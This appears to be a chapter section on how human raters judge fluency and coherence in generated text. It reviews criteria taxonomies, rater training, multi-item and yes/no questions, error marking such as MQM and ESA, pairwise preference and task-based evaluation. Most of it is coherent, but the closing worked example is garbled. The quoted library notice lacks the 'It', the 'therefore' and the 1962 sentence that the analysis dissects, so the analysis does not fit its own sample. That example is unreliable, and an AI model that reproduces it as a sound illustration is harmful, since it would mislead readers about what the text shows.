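Nearly every problem described so far arises because raters must turn one undefined word into one number. Researchers can keep the single rating and define the word better, or they can give raters a different task. Some of these alternatives bring scores closer to the quality people care about, while others only make raters agree more often.

### A shared dictionary of criteria

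The most thorough attempt to standardize the terms is QCET, a taxonomy of 114 quality criteria, each with a name, a definition and published examples. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) classifies an evaluation by what makes a system better in that evaluation, regardless of how the experiment was designed. In one study, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system, and in another, 200 people searched the web. Both studies measured how long the task took, and a better system was one that let people finish sooner, so both belong under Task Completion Speed.

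Belz and colleagues word each definition to complete a sentence that begins "A better system...". For coherence, a better system produces outputs whose content hangs together better. They consider two narrower criteria necessary but not sufficient for coherence: well-orderedness, which concerns the order of the content, and cohesiveness, which concerns the links between its parts. Their definition of fluency only repeats the word, but they add a more helpful note that fluent text flows without making the reader stop, and that a string of very short sentences with the same structure would be readable but not fluent.

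Belz and colleagues took a descriptive approach. They started from 933 evaluations, 478 from the survey by Howcroft and colleagues and 455 from 120 newer papers. They grouped evaluations that assessed the same thing and, where possible, gave each group the name that most researchers used. They argue that prescribing criteria would mean relying on theory from outside the field or on somebody's intuition. They also added branches that seemed logically missing, but kept a new criterion only if they found a published example of it.

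The taxonomy makes it easier to spot a misleading label. Novikova and colleagues, who tested rating methods on restaurant descriptions, called one criterion naturalness and asked whether a native speaker could have produced the text. Belz and colleagues classify this as Native Speaker Likeness, because raters answer the question and may never see the name. In their view, naturalness depends on the situation. For example, "Is your bank account overdrawn" is good English but odd in the middle of a recipe. Misleading labels are still appearing. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on machine translation, uses "fluency" for the proportion of distinct four-word sequences in a text, which QCET covers under non-redundancy of form.

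A standard name helps people who read papers much more than people who rate texts. QCET includes templates for rater questions, and the single-text template for coherence would read roughly "To what degree does the content of this text hang together, ignoring its form?" Two raters could answer that honestly and give the same text a 5 and a 2, because one looks for links between sentences and the other for a steady topic. Belz and colleagues expect two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion to agree on which system is better. Checking this would be a good test of the taxonomy, but the validation they report is of its coverage, and it found only 19 criteria in the 455 newer evaluations that the taxonomy lacked.

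The conference paper doesn't settle on one classification of coherence. It gives coherence as its example of a property that faults in either form or meaning can damage, but a few lines later lists it as a property of content.

Detailed definitions probably help raters somewhat. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people matched damaged texts to the right criteria more often when the definitions were long. This is evidence that detailed definitions help people distinguish the criteria, but the experiment doesn't show whether they apply those distinctions when scoring hundreds of texts.

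In the HEDS 3.0 datasheet, researchers report the systems, sample, raters and ethics of a study, with a separate section for each criterion on how they defined it and had raters judge it. Belz and Thomson would like researchers to complete the form before the experiment, as part of a preregistration, and correct it afterwards. They admit that it takes time, though less with each use. The datasheet doesn't affect the scores, but if the RETRO team had completed one, "relevance to the prompt" would have appeared next to "coherence", and readers could have seen the mismatch at once.

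### Training raters until they agree

In *Collecting Reliable Human Judgements on Machine-Generated Language*, Godwin and Piwek (2016) tried to improve on the evaluation used in a 2010 competition, where judges had scored computer-generated questions on five criteria with minimal guidelines and agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.25 to 0.41). They kept the scales and had three judges train together in three rounds. In each round, every judge scored about 40 practice questions based on nine newspaper sentences. The judges then discussed each case in which two of them differed by more than one point, looked for a general rule, and added it to the guidelines. The number of such cases fell from 48 in the first round to 17 in the second and 3 in the third. The same judges then scored the competition's questions independently.

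| Criterion | Points on the scale | Alpha in the competition | Alpha after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 0.25 | 0.806 |
| Question type | 2 | 0.323 | 0.859 |
| Grammar and fluency | 4 | 0.409 | 0.838 |
| Ambiguity | 3 | 0.334 | 0.688 |
| Variety | 3 | 0.348 | 0.904 |

The peak is 0.904, for variety, and not the 0.94 that Amidei and colleagues quote from this study.

These are large gains, but discussing disagreements can't explain all of them. The scale for question type has only two points, so two judges could never be more than one point apart and never had to discuss a case. Agreement on it still rose from 0.32 to 0.86. Different and perhaps more careful judges may explain that, as may clearer paperwork. The first round dealt mostly with practical matters, including mistakes about which end of a scale was good.

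The same rule let the judges avoid the hard part of rating fluency, which is deciding what counts as natural. On the grammar and fluency scale, a 1 meant that a question was grammatical and natural, and a 2 meant that it was grammatical but didn't read as fluently as one would like. Judges who disagreed about whether a grammatical question sounded natural were only one point apart, so they didn't have to reach agreement.

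Training may also teach raters one arbitrary reading, as Amidei and colleagues object. One rule that the judges adopted shows how this could happen. For ambiguity, they decided to ask whether more information from the source sentence could make the question more specific. Suppose the sentence is "Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes, was born in Warsaw" and the computer asks "Where was Marie Curie born?" The question has one clear answer, so it is unambiguous under the original scheme. But it could mention the Nobel Prizes, so three trained judges who followed the new rule to the letter would agree in marking it down.

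Godwin and Piwek wanted scores that reflect the judgement of ordinary English speakers, even where an expert would disagree, but judges who have been through three rounds of discussion are no longer quite ordinary speakers. Recognising this, the researchers called their figures an upper bound and planned to give the finished guidelines to new judges, to test whether the shared interpretation came from the guidelines or from the discussions. Amidei and colleagues repeatedly revised their guidelines and still found low agreement in a larger group, which suggests that the shared interpretation came from the discussions.

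A cleaner test would be to train two groups of judges separately on the same criterion. Suppose judges within each group then correlate at 0.8. If judges from different groups also correlate at nearly 0.8, both groups interpret the criterion the same way, and that interpretation probably comes from the criterion itself. If the correlation across groups is only 0.3, each group has developed its own interpretation. This test would double the cost of training and would not show whether a shared interpretation is the right one.

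### Several smaller questions

Van der Lee and colleagues doubt that a single rating can capture something as complex as fluency, and recommend several seven-point questions for each criterion. Among the papers they surveyed that reported how many questions they used per criterion, one was the most common number and four was the maximum.

Asking several questions gives a finer score than asking one. The total of five seven-point answers can take 31 values, from 5 to 35. Researchers can also check whether the answers are consistent with each other, usually with Cronbach's alpha. If the questions have similar variances, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the approximate value of alpha, with questions in place of raters. Four questions that correlate at 0.5 have an alpha of about 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, which most researchers would accept. But asking nearly the same thing several times also easily produces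 a high alpha, and it improves reliability without improving validity. For example, raters who have formed a general impression of a text will give much the same answer to "The text is easy to follow", "The text reads well" and "The text makes sense".

Questions improve validity if they cover different parts of the construct. For coherence, one could ask whether the sentences are in a sensible order, whether they are linked, whether the text stays on topic and whether it contradicts itself. The answers may well correlate weakly, and then averaging them would be a mistake. The imaginary System A from the last example of mixed readings, whose sentences connected but whose topic drifted, would score high on links and low on topic for every rater, so nobody would need to guess which reading each rater had in mind. Pham and colleagues found that German readers grouped certain adjectives together,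 and these adjectives are another source of questions. Putting the questions on separate screens may be worthwhile, since van der Lee and colleagues report that answers about different criteria correlate less when raters don't answer them all at once.

Yes-or-no questions also simplify the answer. *SEAHORSE* (2023) contains 96,000 summaries in six languages, with yes-or-no judgements of comprehensibility, repetition, grammar, attribution to the source, main ideas and conciseness. The average of such answers is a percentage, so calculating it doesn't require assuming that the step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale equals the step from 4 to 5. "Raters found 82 per cent of the summaries grammatical" is also easier to understand than a mean of 4.1. The results still depend on how strict the raters are, because one will answer no for a missing comma and another won't.

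Yes/no questions lose detail. Suppose raters' impressions of the texts are normally distributed. If half the texts get a yes, the answers correlate with the underlying impressions at √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If nine in ten do, the correlation is only about 0.58. Modern systems make few grammatical errors, so a yes/no question about grammar now yields little information for the rater's effort.

The six *SEAHORSE* criteria include neither "fluency" nor "coherence", and it isn't obvious that together they cover both. The shuffled bridge summary, which mentions the closure before the cracks that caused it, is grammatical, concise, free of repetition and true to its source. It also contains the main ideas, and a reader can work out what happened. It could therefore get a yes on all six criteria even though its sentences are in the wrong order, so in Messick's terms the criteria underrepresent coherence.

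Checks of single content units go furthest in this direction. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) broke reference summaries into atomic facts and had people decide whether a system's summary contained each one. The bridge summary might yield five facts: engineers found cracks, they found them in March, the council closed the bridge, it did so a week later, and repairs will last until spring. The score is roughly the share of facts that a summary contains. Agreement was high, as one would expect of questions with so little room for interpretation. They collected about 22,000 judgements of summaries from 28 systems.

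This is a valid way to measure whether a summary covers what the reference covers. Making the units smaller would not let it measure coherence, because some of what makes a text coherent isn't in any single unit. The shuffled bridge summary, for example, still contains all five facts. A researcher could instead check each pair of neighbouring sentences for a link, but the passage about Anna's dog, the postman and the blue uniforms would pass every check even though it has no point.

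### Marking errors in the text

Raters can also mark where errors occur. *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) lists types of coherence error in long summaries of books and film scripts, such as a character who appears without introduction, an abrupt change of scene or a contradiction. Annotators marked these errors in 150 summaries, about 6,600 sentences in total. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach to GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books, using eight types of error, and defined a score as the proportion of sentences with none of these errors.

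The share of sentences without errors has a definite meaning, and a developer can look up the sentences behind it. Using a list of errors also requires researchers to define coherence before rating begins. But the score treats all errors alike. A 50-sentence summary with five slightly puzzling references gets 0.90, while one of the same length with a single sentence that treats a dead character as alive gets 0.98. The list for *BooookScore* also includes language errors and unimportant details, which many researchers would not call incoherence. A summary that never makes a point may contain no sentence that a rater can mark.

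Machine translation has the longest experience with these choices. WMT, the field's annual competition, moved to ranking after its 2007 campaign cast doubt on separate fluency and adequacy scales. Raters agreed more on which translation was better, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best translation is any good, and it is hard to compare a dozen versions of a whole document. After a pilot in 2016, the competition switched to direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. These scores are absolute, but it is again unclear exactly what they measure.

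In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional raters mark each faulty passage, grade its severity and assign it to a category. Fluency is a group of error categories, and the score is a weighted count of errors. *In the Blind* gives minor errors a weight of 1, major errors 5 and critical errors 10, so five minor punctuation errors can lower the score as much as one major error. Freitag and colleagues reported in 2021 that professionals using MQM ranked translation systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had given WMT's direct assessments, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. This is some evidence that MQM is more valid, although the two groups differed in expertise as well as in method.

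MQM is expensive. Error span annotation (ESA) drops its error categories. Raters still mark the passages that contain errors and grade each one minor or major, then give a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional raters used ESA for most of the 2025 competition and MQM for two language pairs.

The newest version puts several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) first changed only the instructions, adding a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means, and limiting scores to multiples of five. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100, while time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. They also report a more stable ranking of systems, but their figures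 for this are 0.964 before the change and 0.962 after.

They then varied the number of translations on the screen. Professional translators judged nine systems and a human translator on 97 English segments translated into Japanese:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average gap between two raters | Average gap when one rater repeats a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
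| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Rating three translations at a time was 31 per cent faster than rating one and slightly improved agreement between raters. Raters marked fewer errors, although Zouhar and colleagues had expected them to find more, since spotting a mistake in one translation helps with the next. Raters may have stopped marking borderline cases once they saw that every system made the same choice, or they may have read less carefully. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

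The average scores for the same translations also changed. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four, though several of the score gaps around it were about one point. The experiment's measures of quality cover only speed, agreement and stability, so it doesn't show which ranking is more accurate.

The descriptions for the final score combine meaning and naturalness. A score between 45 and 60 is for a translation with noticeable inaccuracies and awkward phrasing, and a score between 85 and 100 is for one with complete meaning and perfectly natural language. A smooth translation that leaves out an important clause fits neither description, so each rater has to decide how much to lower its score. The ARPA programme introduced separate fluency and adequacy scores in the 1990s to avoid this problem.

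WMT (2026) planned a contrastive human evaluation for the latest competition, with whole documents as context and a protocol based on ESA. ESA records where errors occur and how severe they are but doesn't categorize them, so researchers have to read the marked passages to learn whether a translation's problem is fluency or meaning.

Programs can't yet replace people in marking errors. *In the Blind* tested one on 542 translated documents from the 2025 competition in which people had marked at least one error. It found 46 per cent of those errors, but only 20 per cent of its marks overlapped with any of them. The paper also describes a case in which one system produced fluent Russian when it was supposed to translate a document into Kazakh. All three automatic metrics gave its output the best score.

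### Asking which text is better

A rater who compares two texts doesn't need to know what a 4 means on a rating scale, and strict and generous raters can give the same answer. The result is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred a given system, such as 58 per cent for system A. Van der Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which rankings were more consistent than ratings and depended less on the order of the texts.

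Ten systems form 45 pairs to compare. If raters see only some of these pairs, a system compared only with the strongest others will look worse than it is. Researchers correct for this with statistical models, but the published figure is then an estimate rather than a simple average that readers can check.

Pairwise comparison leaves the criterion just as vague, because raters who understand "coherent" differently will still choose different texts. In the earlier example, raters who looked at links preferred A by 1.1 points and raters who looked at topic preferred B by 0.9. If 48 per cent of raters look at links and the rest at topic, A has the higher average rating, by 0.06 of a point, but B wins 52 per cent of the comparisons. The two methods weigh the readings differently, and comparisons don't record how strongly each group preferred its text.

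Researchers often ask raters for an overall judgement without naming a criterion. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors choose the better of two models' answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that such judgements covered most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. They then had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones.

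Suppose a council has said that a bridge will probably reopen in early March. One summary reads "The bridge reopens on 1 March." Another reads "The bridge should reopen in early March, but the council has not confirmed a date." If 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, they may like its brevity or its confidence, or may not have noticed that it is wrong. A coherence score at least has a name that someone can check against the question raters were asked, whereas an overall preference combines every criterion in unrecorded proportions. Narrower questions also have limits, because raters missed errors in confident answers even when they were looking for errors.

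### Testing whether readers can use the text

Evaluators can test whether a text serves its purpose instead of rating it against criteria, an approach called extrinsic or task-based evaluation. QCET's examples include a study in which people read medical information written by language models and then answered multiple-choice questions about it, and one that timed how long people took to respond to an explanation. The share of correct answers and the response time do not directly measure fluency or coherence, but it is hard to dispute that a text is bad if a patient misunderstands its instructions.

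Such studies are rare. Van der Lee and colleagues found them in 3 per cent of the papers they surveyed from 2018, while an earlier survey of papers from 2005 to 2014 found them in nearly 25 per cent. They are the most expensive kind of evaluation, but they were also expensive in the earlier period. Van der Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in what researchers build. Older systems wrote complete reports for a particular reader, while many newer projects handle one step of the process and have no intended user.

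A rough calculation shows where the money goes. Suppose readers of one system's texts answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly and readers of the other's 80 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent level, researchers need about

7.84 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent answers per system. They also can't show the same person both versions of a text, because that person already knows the answers the second time. A rater with a five-point scale can score both within two minutes.

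Task-based scores are a highly valid measure of whether readers can use a text in the way tested, but a coarse measure of writing quality. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that two texts differing in fluency may convey their message equally well, as long as both reach some minimum. Readers can make up for many flaws, and anyone who reads the shuffled bridge summary can still say why the bridge is shut. A compromise is to have people correct the text and count the changes. Van der Lee and colleagues report a study in which these counts varied much less between people than ratings did, though an editor with strong tastes will change sentences that no reader would have had trouble with.

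### One question rewritten

Suppose raters see this notice with the question "How coherent is this text, from 1 to 5?"

The library will close in June to repair rain damage to the roof over the children's room. Because of the closure, readers can borrow up to twenty books until September.

Every sentence is about the library, so a rater who judges coherence by topic might give the passage a 5. A rater who judges by the links between sentences might give it a 3, because "It" could refer to the roof or the room, and "therefore" seems to draw a conclusion from the year 1962.

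The smaller-question version could be:

> Is it clear what words like "it" refer to? Does each sentence follow sensibly from the one before? Does the text stay on one subject?

Both raters would now probably answer "no", "no" and "yes", and a researcher could report how often each answer occurs. But a text with one slightly vague pronoun gets the same "no" as a text full of them. Contradictions go unrecorded because no question covers them. To produce a single coherence score, the researcher would also have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

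In the error-marking version, raters get an instruction:

> Mark every place where you lost the thread. Call it minor if you could read on, and major if you had to go back or guess.

A developer who sees marks on "It" and "therefore" knows what to fix. However, the total depends on how patiently raters read and how severely they judge each error. With weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, the notice has 2 error points if both marks are minor and 6 if "therefore" is major. A careful reader who marks more errors will also make the text look worse. Raters also have nowhere to mark missing information, such as the date when the library reopens.

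For the task-based version, researchers take the notice away and ask:

> Why is the library closing? When is a book borrowed in May due back?

Most people will say that the roof is damaged, although the notice never connects the damage with the closure. Readers infer the connection themselves, as a coherent text allows them to. The other answers will probably split between September and "it doesn't say", because "until September" could be the date for returning books or the end of the offer. Neither of the other versions asks about this fault, and here readers reveal it without anyone having to define coherence. But the pointless sentence about 1962 doesn't count against the notice, since no question depends on it, and a researcher who wants to test a corrected notice has to find new readers.
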